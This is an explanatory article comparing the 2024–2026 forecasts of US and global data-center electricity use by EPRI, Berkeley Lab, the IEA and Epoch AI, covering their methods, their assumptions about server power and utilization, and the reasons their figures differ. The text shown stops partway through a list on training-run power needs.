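# Forecasts of AI data-center electricity demand, 2024 to 2025

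## What does a forecast of data-center electricity use measure?

Data centers are buildings, or parts of buildings, that house computers for storing and processing data, along with their power and cooling equipment. They run websites, cloud services, company databases and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith et al., 2024) estimates that US data centers used about 176 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2023, or 4.4% of the national total, up from 76 TWh in 2018. Four studies from May 2024 to April 2025 shaped much of the later discussion of future demand.

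The earliest of these forecasts was *Powering Intelligence* (2024), a white paper from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that does research for electric utilities. S&P Global (2024) dates it to May 28. EPRI wanted an early assessment of how much electricity US data centers might use by 2030, nationally and by state.

Shehabi and colleagues wrote their report for the US Department of Energy (DOE). Most of them worked at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), a federal research laboratory. Congress had asked for an update of the laboratory's 2016 report in the Energy Act of 2020, and DOE released it on December 20 (DOE 2024). The update estimates US data-center electricity use back to 2014 and projects it to 2028.

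The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises its member governments, published a global forecast in April 2025. Its *Energy demand from AI*, a chapter of a larger report on energy and AI, gives a main projection for 2030 and several alternative cases that extend to 2035.

In August 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, which examines whether the computation behind the largest AI training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year. It considers electricity as one of four possible obstacles. Its central figures are for the power a single US developer could obtain, while the other three institutions projected what data centers as a whole would use.

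### What uses the electricity

Servers, the computers that do the processing, use around 60% of the electricity in a modern data center, according to the IEA. Storage uses about 5% and networking equipment up to 5%. Most of the rest goes to cooling, which uses about 7% in an efficient "hyperscale" center (the very large kind operated by Amazon, Google and Microsoft) and over 30% in a less efficient center that a company runs for its own use.

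The usual measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a facility's total electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.4, every kilowatt-hour of computing needs another 0.4 for cooling and other support. Shehabi and colleagues at Berkeley Lab put the US average at 1.4 in 2023, while EPRI reported an average that had stalled near 1.6. A total of 176 TWh at a PUE of 1.4 implies about 126 TWh of computing, and the same computing at 1.6 would use 201 TWh in total, or 25 TWh more. The Berkeley Lab average leans toward large, efficient sites because most servers are there. It also comes from simulations that assume cooling systems work as designed, which the researchers acknowledge they rarely do. EPRI put computing equipment at only 40–50% of a data center's electricity use, which implies a PUE of 2 or more and is inconsistent with its reported average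 of 1.6.

Ordinary servers run on central processing units (CPUs). An accelerated server adds specialized chips, most often graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel, as AI models require. Shehabi and colleagues assume that a typical two-CPU server of 2023 draws 600 watts at full load. They estimate from measurements that a server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs averages about 7.9 kilowatts during intensive training, compared with its rated power (the maximum on its specification sheet) of 10.2 kilowatts. Training also keeps an accelerated server busy for most of the year, whereas ordinary servers in small company data centers run, on average, at less than a fifth of their capacity.

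AI accounts for only part of the total. Accelerated servers used a little over 40 of the 176 TWh in 2023, before cooling. The total also depends on what analysts count. EPRI and Berkeley Lab both leave out cryptocurrency mining. Fortune's *Data centers went from 3% of Oregon's power use to 23%* (2026) cites a Harvard-led estimate of roughly 82 TWh a year for 403 US data centers. Berkeley Lab's update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), gives more than twice that, 192 TWh, for 2024. The estimates need not conflict, because the Harvard figure covers hyperscale centers, as Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) notes, while Berkeley Lab counts everything down to server closets.

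### Energy, average load and capacity

A terawatt-hour is a unit of energy, an amount used over time. A gigawatt (GW) is a unit of power, the rate of use at one moment. A constant load of 1 GW over the 8,760 hours of a year adds up to 8.76 TWh, so the 2023 figure converts as follows:

176 TWh ÷ 8.76 ≈ 20 GW of average load

20 GW ÷ 0.5 ≈ 40 GW of power capacity

Power capacity is the most that a data center's equipment and grid connection can supply. It sits well above average load because operators keep spare equipment for outages and maintenance, and because servers seldom reach their rated power even when busy. The 0.5 is capacity utilization, average load as a share of capacity. (Server utilization, how hard the computers themselves work, is a separate quantity.)

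As a rule of thumb, data centers draw 50% of their capacity on average. Epoch AI got a figure of 60% from Dominion, the largest utility in Northern Virginia, and 40–50% from experts, so it estimated US capacity at 33 to 50 GW. Smith and colleagues also use 50%, but warn that the real value is not well documented. "Capacity" is also ambiguous. It can mean the computing load a building can serve or the grid connection its owner has requested, which includes cooling and a margin. In a talk named after the report, *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith (2025) cautioned that a facility's nameplate gigawatts may not correspond to "any value that can be used to convert to estimated consumption."

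Electricity use can also rise while capacity stays the same. In one scenario from Smith and colleagues, AI servers run harder and draw more power when idle. Data centers then use about a fifth more electricity with the same equipment, and utilization rises from 50% to about 60%.

A figure in gigawatts may be average load or capacity, so it needs checking before it is compared with another. EPRI (2026), in slides on its updated scenarios, puts US data centers at 21–22 GW in 2024. Multiplying by 8.76, for the 8,760 hours in a year, gives 184–193 TWh, in line with Berkeley Lab's 192 TWh, so these gigawatts must be average load. The gigawatts in announcements of new sites are usually capacity. A 5 GW campus would use about 44 TWh a year at full capacity and 22 TWh at 50% utilization.

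### Shares of national electricity

Forecasters often give data-center demand as a percentage of US electricity use, which also depends on a forecast of all other demand. EPRI assumed in 2024 that all other demand would grow 1% a year to 2030. Smith and colleagues took their national total from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability. That total implies that other demand will grow by 926 TWh, or 24%, from 2024 to 2030, about 3.6% a year.

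Berkeley Lab's estimates imply that electricity use outside data centers was roughly 3,890 TWh in 2024. The table applies each growth assumption to that figure and combines the result with two round numbers for data-center use in 2030.

| Data-center use in 2030 | Share if other demand grows 1% a year (to about 4,130 TWh) | Share if other demand grows 24% in six years (to about 4,820 TWh) |
|---|---|---|
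| 400 TWh | 8.8% | 7.7% |
| 600 TWh | 12.7% | 11.1% |

If total electricity use grew at the faster rate, data centers would have to use 700 TWh instead of 600 to reach the same 12.7% share. A forecaster who also expects higher total use can therefore raise the data-center forecast considerably and still report nearly the same share.

The 24% is uncertain because it is what remains after Smith and colleagues subtract their own data-center estimate from NERC's total, so it holds only if NERC allowed for a similar amount of data-center use. It is also fast growth by recent standards. Walton (2026), in *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027*, reported that the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics, expected total electricity use, including data centers, to rise 2% in 2026 and again in 2027. If other demand grows more slowly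 than NERC's total implies, the same data centers will make up a larger share of the total.

The percentages also differ in smaller ways. EPRI refers in one place to a share of electricity generation and in another to a share of consumption. Generation is larger because some power is lost on the way to customers. Berkeley Lab's 2024 report gives percentages for 2028, while EPRI's are for 2030.

### Three ways of estimating

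EIA states that no source comprehensively measures energy use at data centers, Voltgrid News reports. In March 2026, the agency launched voluntary pilots in Texas, Washington state and the Northern Virginia–DC area (EIA, 2026). Voltgrid News also reports that in November 2026 it proposed a yearly survey of every US site with at least 1 megawatt of computing capacity, which would have about 1,400 respondents and begin in 2027. For now, even the figures for past years are estimates. Shehabi and colleagues, following Mytton and Ashtine's 2022 review of 46 studies, group the estimation methods into three types.

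A bottom-up model starts from the equipment:

electricity use = (number of devices × average power per device × hours in the year, summed over all types of equipment) × PUE

Analysts estimate the number of devices in use, called the installed base, from past shipments and an assumed lifetime. The method can capture a change in technology, such as the arrival of GPUs, because it counts each kind of machine separately. Its main weakness is that it requires data that companies do not publish. Researchers buy shipment figures from market analysts and fill gaps with assumptions, and beyond a few years the shipment figures are themselves forecasts. The assumptions can be wrong. Berkeley Lab's 2016 report, for example, assumed that the power draw of the largest servers would grow 7% a year, reaching 20 kilowatts by 2020. When the lab revisited the question in 2024, the most powerful servers on the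 market drew about 10 kilowatts.

Top-down estimates scale up measured totals, such as an operator's electricity bills and data traffic. In 2014, Malmodin and colleagues combined Swedish measurements from sites including large data centers, offices, shops and some 11,000 network sites with equipment statistics to reach a global figure. The method is attractive because it uses real measurements, but totals provide little information about the machines behind them, so it works poorly when the technology changes. The link between data traffic and electricity use has also weakened. Mytton and Ashtine found only one study that relied on this method alone.

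Extrapolation takes a starting value from one of the other methods and applies a growth rate:

use after *n* years = starting value × (1 + growth rate)ⁿ

Projecting electricity use at a constant growth rate takes little data, but the result depends entirely on the starting value and the growth rate. From a base of 100 TWh, growth of 10% a year gives 195 TWh after seven years, and growth of 15% gives 266 TWh. If the true starting value is 10% higher, every later value is also 10% higher, and the gap in terawatt-hours widens as the total grows.

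EPRI's 2024 projections are extrapolations. Berkeley Lab's model is bottom-up. IEA's model is essentially bottom-up too, and its key input is industry projections of server shipments. Epoch AI extrapolated the growth of US data-center capacity and then estimated how much of that capacity one company could devote to a single training run.

### Why use stayed flat and then rose

US data-center electricity use roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005. From about 2010 to 2016 it barely grew, although the services that data centers provided expanded enormously. Shehabi and colleagues estimated it at about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016. Companies were moving their computing out of their own server rooms and into large shared or cloud facilities, where each server did more work and cooling took less power. Servers also did more computation per watt and drew less power when idle. Annual US server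 shipments stayed between 2.8 and 3.4 million from the mid-2000s through 2016.

After that, server shipments climbed, passing 6.5 million in 2022. Electricity use by accelerated servers for AI rose from less than 2 TWh in 2017 to more than 40 TWh in 2023. Ordinary servers added nearly 30 TWh between 2014 and 2023, so AI was the largest new source of demand but not the only one. EPRI also points to streaming and video calls during the COVID-19 pandemic, and to slowing efficiency gains, as reasons for the growth.

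The rise in data-center electricity use was hard to predict while use was still flat. In a 2016 report, Berkeley Lab projected that use would hold steady through 2020 if current trends continued, and fall if operators improved efficiency further. None of the report's scenarios included the rise of AI, and the lab's later estimates for 2018 to 2020 exceeded them all.

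## How did EPRI project US demand, and why did it raise its figures?

In May 2024, EPRI projected US data-center electricity use to 2030 by applying four growth rates to an estimate of 2023 use. In 2026 it counted data-center projects instead and arrived at figures nearly twice as high.

### Four growth rates from one starting value

EPRI put use in 2023 at 152 TWh. This is an average, because the datasets behind it disagreed about recent years. On EPRI's chart each projection is a band, whose width carries the disagreement forward to 2030. In the highest scenario, use grows 15% a year:

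152 TWh × 1.15⁷ ≈ 152 × 2.66 ≈ 404 TWh

The other three scenarios repeat the calculation with lower rates.

| Scenario | Growth per year | Origin of the rate | Use in 2030 | Share of US electricity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.7% | Statista projection of the industry's financial growth | 196 TWh | 4.6% |
| Moderate | 5% | Expert assessment commissioned by EPRI | 214 TWh | 5.0% |
| High | 10% | McKinsey estimate and another commissioned assessment | 296 TWh | 6.8% |
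| Higher | 15% | Commissioned assessment that expected rapid AI growth and limited efficiency gains | 404 TWh | 9.1% |

The growth rates vary in quality. Statista, a market-data company, forecast growth in monetary terms, which may differ from growth in electricity use, and it published before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The other three rates are based wholly or partly on the judgment of experts EPRI commissioned. EPRI called the exercise a "bounding analysis" of sources surveyed as of November 2023, six months before the paper came out. It assigned no probabilities to the scenarios and warned that the factors behind them were "changing almost daily."

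EPRI's fastest scenario, with 15% annual growth, implied that data centers would use 175 TWh in 2024. Berkeley Lab later estimated that year's use at 192 TWh, which is above EPRI's range and only 4 TWh below the slowest scenario's figure for 2030.

### The same growth in every state

EPRI also published projections for 44 states, applying the national growth rates to each. Virginia's data centers used 33.9 TWh in 2023, about 26% of the state's electricity. In the 15% growth scenario, they reach 89.9 TWh, or 46%. The share in North Dakota rises from 15% to 31%, and in Texas, a much larger market, from under 5% to almost 11%.

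These figures are based on every state growing at the same pace, which EPRI itself called unlikely. Developers look for cheap power, land and good network connections, and they go elsewhere when a region runs short. The method can be far off, as in Indiana, where data centers used 0.19% of the state's electricity in 2023. Even the 15% scenario put their share below 0.5% in 2030. Two years later, EPRI named Indiana as one of seven states, besides Virginia, where the share could pass 20% by 2030.

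### The 2.9 watt-hours per ChatGPT query

The best-known number in EPRI's 2024 paper is 2.9 watt-hours (Wh) for a ChatGPT request, about ten times as much as a Google search, but it has little to do with the paper's projections. It comes from *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence* (de Vries, 2023), a commentary that relied on an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis had suggested that OpenAI needed 3,617 servers to run ChatGPT, which implies 564 megawatt-hours a day, or 2.9 Wh for each of about 195 million requests. The figure was calculated from that estimate, without anyone having measured a query. ZME Science traces the search figure, 0.3 Wh, to a number that Google published in 2009.

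Later estimates for an ordinary text query are about a tenth as high. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use* arrived at roughly 0.3 Wh in 2025, mainly by assuming shorter answers and newer chips. Google then published a measurement from its own operations in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), which found that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh of this, and the rest went to ordinary processors and memory, idle backup machines and cooling. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) lists two more figures, 0.34 Wh from OpenAI for an average query and 0.31 Wh from Microsoft Research for a median prompt. It uses all three company figures only as outside comparisons, because the exact workloads behind them are unknown.

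Some queries use far more than 2.9 Wh. Epoch AI estimated almost 40 Wh for a question that comes with about 200 pages of text. Reasoning models, which produce long intermediate working before they answer, also use more energy. The comparison table in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) lists benchmark medians of 0.04 Wh for Llama 3.1 70B, a conventional model, and 20.9 Wh for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. *TokWatt* (2026), a database of such figures, likewise cites modeled estimates of tens of watt-hours for reasoning models. A figure for a typical query is therefore of little use for estimating total demand unless one also knows how many queries are long or need extended reasoning.

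Correcting the 2.9 Wh figure does not lower EPRI's projections. EPRI's growth scenarios cite Statista, McKinsey, expert interviews and two real-estate firms that track data centers, but not de Vries's commentary. Even at 564 megawatt-hours a day, ChatGPT would have used only about 0.2 TWh a year, or 0.14% of EPRI's starting value.

### What an extrapolation can get wrong

A more serious objection is that the projection depends on the starting value and the growth rate. If demand starts at Berkeley Lab's 176 TWh for 2023 and grows 15% a year, it reaches 468 TWh in 2030, 64 TWh more than EPRI's figure. An error of one percentage point in the growth rate changes the result by about 25 TWh. The choice among EPRI's four rates matters far more, because the highest and lowest give results 208 TWh apart. EPRI's method includes no way to choose among the rates.

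Critics also object that utilities tend to overestimate demand, as many did in the 2010s while national electricity use stayed nearly flat. They may be doing so again. *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025), from the power-sector consultancy Grid Strategies, adds up the forecasts that utilities and grid planners file with federal regulators. The total forecast for five-year growth in national peak demand rose from 24 GW in 2022 to 166 GW in 2025. Data centers account for about 55% of the 2025 figure, or some 90 GW. After comparing this with market analysts' reports, Grid Strategies judged the data-center part too high by roughly 25 GW, but cautioned that the overall forecast could still prove too low.

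This objection is weak against EPRI's 2024 paper, which took its growth rates from market research and experts, and whose projections have so far been too low. The objection matters more for the 2026 update because it relies on developers' plans, the same kind of information that can inflate a utility's forecast.

### From growth rates to a list of projects

EPRI revised its figures once before changing its method. *Powering Data Centers* (EPRI, October 2024) used growth rates of 6%, 12% and 18% and projected that data centers would use 5–11% of US electricity in 2030. EPRI did not extrapolate from the applications developers had submitted to utilities because many were speculative or duplicates, so the resulting projection would probably be an upper bound.

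Sixteen months later, EPRI turned to developers' plans but counted only part of them. Wilson, Blanford and colleagues (2026) started from the capacity already operating in each state and added projects under construction or announced in *Powering Intelligence 2026*. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) gives the share of each group that the scenarios assume will be running by 2030.

| Scenario | Under construction | Advanced planning | Early planning | Share of US electricity in 2030 |
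|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Most | 25% | None | 9% |
| Medium | All | 75% | 10% | 13% |
| High | All | All | 30% | 17% |

In energy terms, the range is roughly 380 to 790 TWh, up from 177–192 TWh in 2024. The new low scenario is close to the highest scenario from May 2024.

EPRI describes the new range as about 60% above its 2024 projections. That fits the October scenarios, not the better-known ones from May. Applying October's lowest and highest growth rates to 152 TWh gives about 229 and 485 TWh, and adding 60% brings these to 366 and 775 TWh. The new range is about 95% above May's 196–404 TWh, though a small part of that gap exists because the May paper left out cryptocurrency mining and the later studies include it.

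EPRI attributes the increase mainly to a surge of projects announced or started in the preceding 18 months. EPRI also expects data centers to use more of their capacity, which accounts for some of the increase. In the low scenario, computing capacity (excluding cooling) grows by 27–60%, from 35–44 GW in 2024 to 56 GW in 2030, while electricity use doubles. Average load, including cooling, rises from roughly half of computing capacity to 77% in the low scenario and 68% in the high one.

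Some increase is plausible, because new sites take years to fill with equipment and AI training keeps servers busy, but these values are high. EPRI's October 2024 paper reported that data centers served by Dominion, the Virginia utility, had about 5 GW of nominal capacity in 2023 and a combined peak of 3.1 GW, or 62% of that capacity. Their average load must have been lower than the peak. If data centers in 2030 use a similar share of their capacity, EPRI's totals are too high even if developers finish every project it counted.

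### Do announced projects overstate demand?

EPRI had described the problem of duplicate requests in its first paper. A utility may hear about one project from both the company that will own it and developers hoping to build it, and the same company may approach utilities in several places. Each utility sees only its own requests, so adding up requests across utilities counts some projects more than once.

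Utilities disagree about how to correct for this. EPRI surveyed 25 of them, nearly all in the United States, for *Utility Experiences and Trends Regarding Data Centers* (2024). Of the 24 that explained how they forecast, ten counted the full capacity requested, although most of these phased it in over time. Eight applied a discount and six left the requests out. One utility cut every request by 20%. If two utilities did that with the same project, their combined forecasts would still count it as 1.6 projects.

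The survey also suggests that utilities expect less demand from data centers than has been requested. At ten utilities, requests totaled at least half of current peak demand, but none of those that gave a five-year forecast expected data centers to exceed 35% of its load.

EPRI's 2026 scenarios guard against double counting by giving less weight to projects at an earlier stage. A developer can file the same plan in three states but will rarely start building it in all three, so the projects under construction should contain few duplicates. The low scenario leaves out projects in early planning. The high scenario is more likely to include duplicates because it counts every project in advanced planning and 30% of those in early planning. These percentages are assumptions about how many projects will go ahead. Thomas Wilson, who led the study, told Marshall (2026), in *Data centers’ share of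 US electricity seen doubling by 2030*, that there was "a lot of uncertainty" about this. In October 2026, EPRI still warned in a summary on its *DCFlex Deliverables* page that requested capacity alone is not a reliable guide to future load.

Limited power supplies and shortages of grid equipment can delay or stop even real projects. Marshall also reports a finding by the research firm Sightline Climate that about a third of the data centers due to open in 2026 might be late or never get built for these reasons. Delays affect a 2030 projection less than cancellations do, because a site that opens in 2028 instead of 2026 still counts in full if it has had time to fill up.

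A list of projects can also be incomplete. EPRI wrote in 2024 that a large data center takes two to three years to build and bring online, so a company could announce a site in 2027 and have it running by 2030, and no list from early 2026 would include it. EPRI considers current announcements a reasonable guide up to 2030 and expects later growth to depend on projects not yet announced. Missing projects may offset some of the duplicates in the last year or two before 2030, though how many is unknown.

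EPRI checked its range against Berkeley Lab's December 2024 projections, which start from equipment shipments, and found the two roughly consistent through 2028. This gives some reassurance that duplicate filings did not inflate EPRI's range, because a developer who files the same project with three utilities still needs only one set of servers.

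## What do forecasts built on server shipments show?

Berkeley Lab's projections start from the number of servers companies buy. In December 2024 it projected that US data centers would use 325–580 TWh in 2028, and in June 2026 it projected 649 TWh for 2030. The IEA applied much the same method to the whole world but projected only 426 TWh for the US in 2030.

### From shipments to a national total

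Shehabi and colleagues began with data from the market-research firm IDC, which tracks US server shipments and forecasts them several years ahead. IDC counts GPUs separately, so they used estimates from another firm, Omdia, to work out how many servers held two, four or eight GPUs.

They then assumed that servers lasted 4.4 years until 2019, rising to 5.7 years by 2023 as large cloud companies kept their machines longer. If companies bought 6 million servers every year and kept each for 5.7 years, the installed base would be about 34 million.

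To reach a national total, the researchers multiplied the installed base of each server type by its average power, added storage and networking equipment, and applied a separate PUE to each type of data center.

### The power draw of one AI server

Average power is the hardest of these inputs to establish, because a server's draw changes with its workload. Shehabi and colleagues simplify by treating an AI server as either operating or idle:

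average power = (operating power × share of time operating) + (idle power × share of time idle)

They set operating power at 70% of rated power and idle power at 20%. A server with eight H100 GPUs, rated at 10.2 kilowatts (kW), therefore draws 7.14 kW when operating and 2.04 kW when idle. For training, they assume that it operates 80% of the time:

(7.14 kW × 0.8) + (2.04 kW × 0.2) ≈ 6.1 kW

For inference, the 2026 update assumes 20% by 2030:

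(7.14 kW × 0.2) + (2.04 kW × 0.8) ≈ 3.1 kW

The same machine therefore uses twice as much electricity in a year of training as in a year of inference.

The 70% figure comes from nine training runs on H100 servers. Brookhaven National Laboratory measured three of them, and the cloud provider Sustainable Metal Cloud published data on the other six. Average power ranged from 4.6 kW for an image-recognition model to 7.8 kW for a language model, and no server exceeded 8.8 kW even briefly. Shehabi and colleagues give the average during training as 74% of rated power in one place and about 78% in another, which refers to workloads that keep the chips fully busy. They chose 70% because commercial servers also run less demanding jobs. The choice looks reasonable because the five language-model runs average 7.2 kW, which is 70% of rated power. A measurement of about 18% also supports the idle figure.

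The researchers had almost no data on how heavily companies use their inference servers, so in 2024 they assumed 40% utilization, half the level for training. At 40%, the server in the example averages 4.1 kW.

### Results of the 2024 model

The model projects growth from 176 TWh in 2023 to 325–580 TWh in 2028, or 6.7–12.0% of US electricity. The biggest reason for the wide range is that Shehabi and colleagues used two IDC forecasts of GPU shipments. The higher one, from 2024, reflects that year's surge in AI activity. Using the lower one, from 2023, amounts to assuming that the surge would not last. AI servers make up 8 to 12 million of the nearly 37 million servers in use in 2028, depending on the forecast.

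The researchers also varied operating power between 60% and 80% of rated power. By the formula above, going from 60% to 80% raises an H100 server's average power by 22% for inference and 31% for training. Smaller variations in utilization and cooling account for the rest.

The low end of the range combines the low values for all the assumptions, and the high end combines the high values. Both ends are therefore unlikely if the errors in the assumptions are independent, but the 2024 report gives no central estimate.

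### The 2026 update

Smith and colleagues gave a central estimate in June 2026, using data available by the end of 2025. Their reference case rises from 192 TWh in 2024 to 464 TWh in 2028 and 649 TWh in 2030. The 2028 value is near the middle of the earlier range.

Their figures for past years are slightly lower than before. They report 14% growth from 2023 to 2024, which implies about 168 TWh in 2023 instead of 176. The main reason is that IDC had reduced its count of GPUs shipped in 2023 and 2024. The researchers also lowered their estimate of inference utilization after several industry experts told them that 40% was too high. Companies have to install enough servers for the busiest hours, and many are lightly used for the rest of the day.

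IDC also cut its forecasts for later years, in some cases halving the number of AI chips it expected to ship in 2030. But its revenue forecasts rose, because it now expected companies to buy fewer but larger and more powerful chips. A lower chip count therefore does not imply lower electricity use. The update also adds custom AI chips (application-specific integrated circuits, or ASICs), such as those Google designs for its own data centers. The 2024 model covered only GPUs.

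Smith and colleagues changed a few assumptions at a time to see how much each one matters.

| Scenario | Change from the reference case | Use in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference case | None | 649 TWh |
| Consolidated Deployment | 15% fewer GPUs and ASICs | 578 TWh |
| High ASIC | 15% more ASICs | 664 TWh |
| Low Accelerator Lifetime | Accelerated servers last 4 years instead of 5 | 590 TWh |
| High Inference Energy | Inference utilization of 30% instead of 20%, and idle power of 30% of rated power instead of 20% | 782 TWh |
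| All low values combined | Includes slightly lower training utilization | 521 TWh |
| All high values combined | Includes slightly higher training utilization and longer lifetimes | 843 TWh |

Shortening the lifetime by a fifth lowers the total by only 9%. Because shipments are growing, the servers that retire early belong to the smallest and least powerful group. The change also does not affect ordinary servers.

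The inference assumptions have the largest effect, partly because inference accounts for most of the AI computing in this projection. Smith and colleagues expect training's share of AI servers' power use to fall from about 35% in 2024 to 20% in 2030. Idle power also matters because utilization is low. In the H100 example, a server that operates 20% of the time uses more than half its electricity while idle. Raising both utilization and idle power to 30% increases the server's average power by 40%, from 3.1 to 4.3 kW.

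These influential assumptions also have the weakest evidence. Some industry experts suggested to the researchers that idle power could reach 50% of rated power where companies keep servers ready to answer users quickly. A hardware architect at a large chipmaker supported the original 20% but did not confirm that it holds once customers run the machines. Measurements from working inference sites would narrow the range considerably.

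### The IEA's global projection

The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) projected that data centers worldwide would use about 945 TWh in 2030, up from 415 TWh in 2024. The agency used Berkeley Lab's method and took server lifetimes, power draw and utilization from the lab's December 2024 report. Its main shipment data also came from IDC. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between independent studies.

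Accelerated servers account for almost half of the growth. Their electricity use rises 30% a year, compared with 9% for conventional servers. Most of the growth is in the United States, where data centers' electricity use rises from 183 to 426 TWh, and China, where it rises from 102 to 277 TWh. In Europe it rises from 68 to 113 TWh. The regional figures are less certain than the global one because the IEA divided the world's equipment among countries using market data and indicators such as how digitalized each economy is.

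The central projection is called the Base Case. The three alternatives, with their results for 2035, are:

- **Lift-Off** assumes faster adoption of AI and a chip industry that can expand to meet demand. Developers also avoid congested grids by choosing other locations and generating more power on site. Data centers use over 1,700 TWh in 2035, or 4.4% of the world's electricity.
- **High Efficiency** has the same demand for computing as the Base Case, but companies meet it with better software, more specialized chips and more efficient buildings. Use reaches about 970 TWh, or 2.6%.
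- **Headwinds** assumes that companies struggle to make money from AI and that local constraints delay construction. Use levels off at around 700 TWh, less than 2%.

The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (April 2026) estimated global data-center electricity use at 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than the year before, and projected about 950 TWh for 2030. The revision changed the Base Case very little and the other cases more.

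| Case | 2030, as projected in 2025 | 2030, as projected in 2026 | 2035, as projected in 2025 | 2035, as projected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | 1,264 TWh | 1,008 TWh | 1,719 TWh | 1,637 TWh |
| Base | 946 TWh | 945 TWh | 1,193 TWh | 1,193 TWh |
| High Efficiency | 792 TWh | 868 TWh | 972 TWh | 1,013 TWh |
| Headwinds | 669 TWh | 833 TWh | 707 TWh | 942 TWh |

The range for 2030 shrank from almost 600 TWh to 175 TWh. The IEA lowered the top of the range because shortages make very fast growth less likely in the next few years. Transformers take two to three years to arrive and gas turbines about five, and in many places a grid connection takes five to ten. Manufacturers also cannot produce enough of the specialized memory that AI servers need, and the IEA expects this shortage to last until at least late 2027. After 2030, it thinks demand could exceed its current cases as new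 factories relieve the shortages and people increasingly use AI agents, which need far more computing per task than a simple chatbot.

The IEA describes the Headwinds and High Efficiency cases as "largely unchanged," but its tables show that the Headwinds projection for 2035 rose by a third and no longer levels off. Strong investment in 2025 and 2026 appears to have made the original Headwinds projection implausible.

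### Why the US figures for 2030 differ

Smith and colleagues at Berkeley Lab project that US data centers will use 223 TWh (52%) more electricity in 2030 than the IEA projects. The two sets of figures differ little for 2024 and 2025. The IEA puts US use at 183 TWh in 2024 and 224 TWh in 2025, while Smith and colleagues estimate 192 TWh in 2024 and 22% growth in 2025, to about 234 TWh. From 2025 to 2030, use grows by about 14% a year in the IEA's projection and by 23% in Berkeley Lab's.

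The IEA's projection came out 14 months earlier, before much of the increase in AI investment, which may explain part of the disagreement. But the two institutions already disagreed when they were working with data from about the same time. In the IEA's original US projection, steady growth from 183 to 426 TWh would pass through about 320 TWh in 2028, slightly below the bottom of the range that Berkeley Lab had published in December 2024. The IEA also kept its US figure at 426 TWh in April 2026, when it had newer shipment projections from Omdia. This is weaker evidence, because the tables also repeat the earlier US capacity and PUE for 2030, which suggests that the agency reaffirmed its figure without fully recalculating it.

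Cooling and other overhead explain part of the gap. Smith and colleagues expect an average US PUE of 1.36 in 2030, while the IEA expects 1.23. Using the IEA's value would lower Berkeley Lab's total by 62 TWh, to about 587 TWh.

The location of chips may explain another part. IDC had no US figure for ASICs, so Smith and colleagues counted all ASICs worldwide as being in the US. They note, however, that Google also rents out its chips from sites abroad. In their High ASIC scenario, a 15% increase in these chips adds 15 TWh, which implies that all of them use roughly 100 TWh. If half were in other countries, the US total would fall by about 50 TWh.

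Utilization assumptions have the opposite effect. The IEA took its values from Berkeley Lab's 2024 report, which assumed that inference servers operate 40% of the time. If Smith and colleagues had kept that value instead of lowering it to 20%, their formula would give a total more than 100 TWh higher. The lower value therefore makes the disagreement about equipment less visible in the totals.

Allowing for cooling, location and utilization leaves a difference of roughly 200 TWh, which must come mainly from how many AI servers each institution expects in the United States and how powerful they are. Smith and colleagues also point to shipments as the reason for the gap. Their assumptions make it possible to estimate its size:

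1. AI servers use 55% of the 649 TWh, or about 357 TWh before cooling. This is an average load of 41 GW.
2. With 20% of AI power going to training and 80% to inference, the servers draw about 36% of their rated power on average. A load of 41 GW therefore requires servers with a combined rated power of about 113 GW.
3. At a lifetime of five years, companies would have to install about 23 GW a year.

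Berkeley Lab appears to expect about twice as much new AI equipment in the United States as the IEA does. The IEA expects about 20 GW of accelerated servers a year worldwide by 2030, and it places just under half of global computing capacity in the United States. The comparison is rough because Berkeley Lab's AI servers include some without accelerators.

The memory shortage makes the IEA's lower figure more plausible for the next year or two. Analysts cited by the agency estimate that current memory production can support at most 25 GW of AI servers a year worldwide through 2027, and in Berkeley Lab's projection, the United States alone eventually takes nearly that much. Smith and colleagues also do not model limits on grid power, so they count every server as running once a company buys it.

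For 2028 to 2030, the IEA's figure looks too cautious. Manufacturers are already building new memory factories, which take about two years to bring into operation, yet the agency's 20 GW a year in 2030 is still below the current ceiling. Shipment data are less useful for those years because chip buyers place orders only six months to two years ahead. Estimates of US data-center electricity use in 2026 should give an early indication of which projection is closer. Berkeley Lab's reference case implies about 302 TWh, while the IEA's average growth rate implies about 255 TWh.

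## Will electricity limit the largest AI training runs by 2030?

A training run is the continuous computation that produces an AI model. In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated that one developer could secure about 8 GW of power for a single run by 2030, and that the largest run would need about 6 GW if the computing power used for training kept growing fourfold a year. Epoch AI has since forecast similar or larger runs, and the biggest AI sites of 2026 are growing at roughly the pace those runs would require.

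### What a run in 2030 would need

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP (floating-point operations), the individual calculations a computer performs. Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on 16,000 H100 GPUs. Each of these chips draws up to 700 watts, or 1,700 watts with its share of servers, networking and cooling:

16,000 GPUs × 1,700 W ≈ 27 MW

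Fourfold annual growth leads to a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. That is 5,000 times the size of the Llama run and about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, roughly the same jump as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Power would grow much less, for three reasons:

- **Better hardware.** Computation per watt has improved about 28% a year, which would make chips about 4 times as efficient by 2030.
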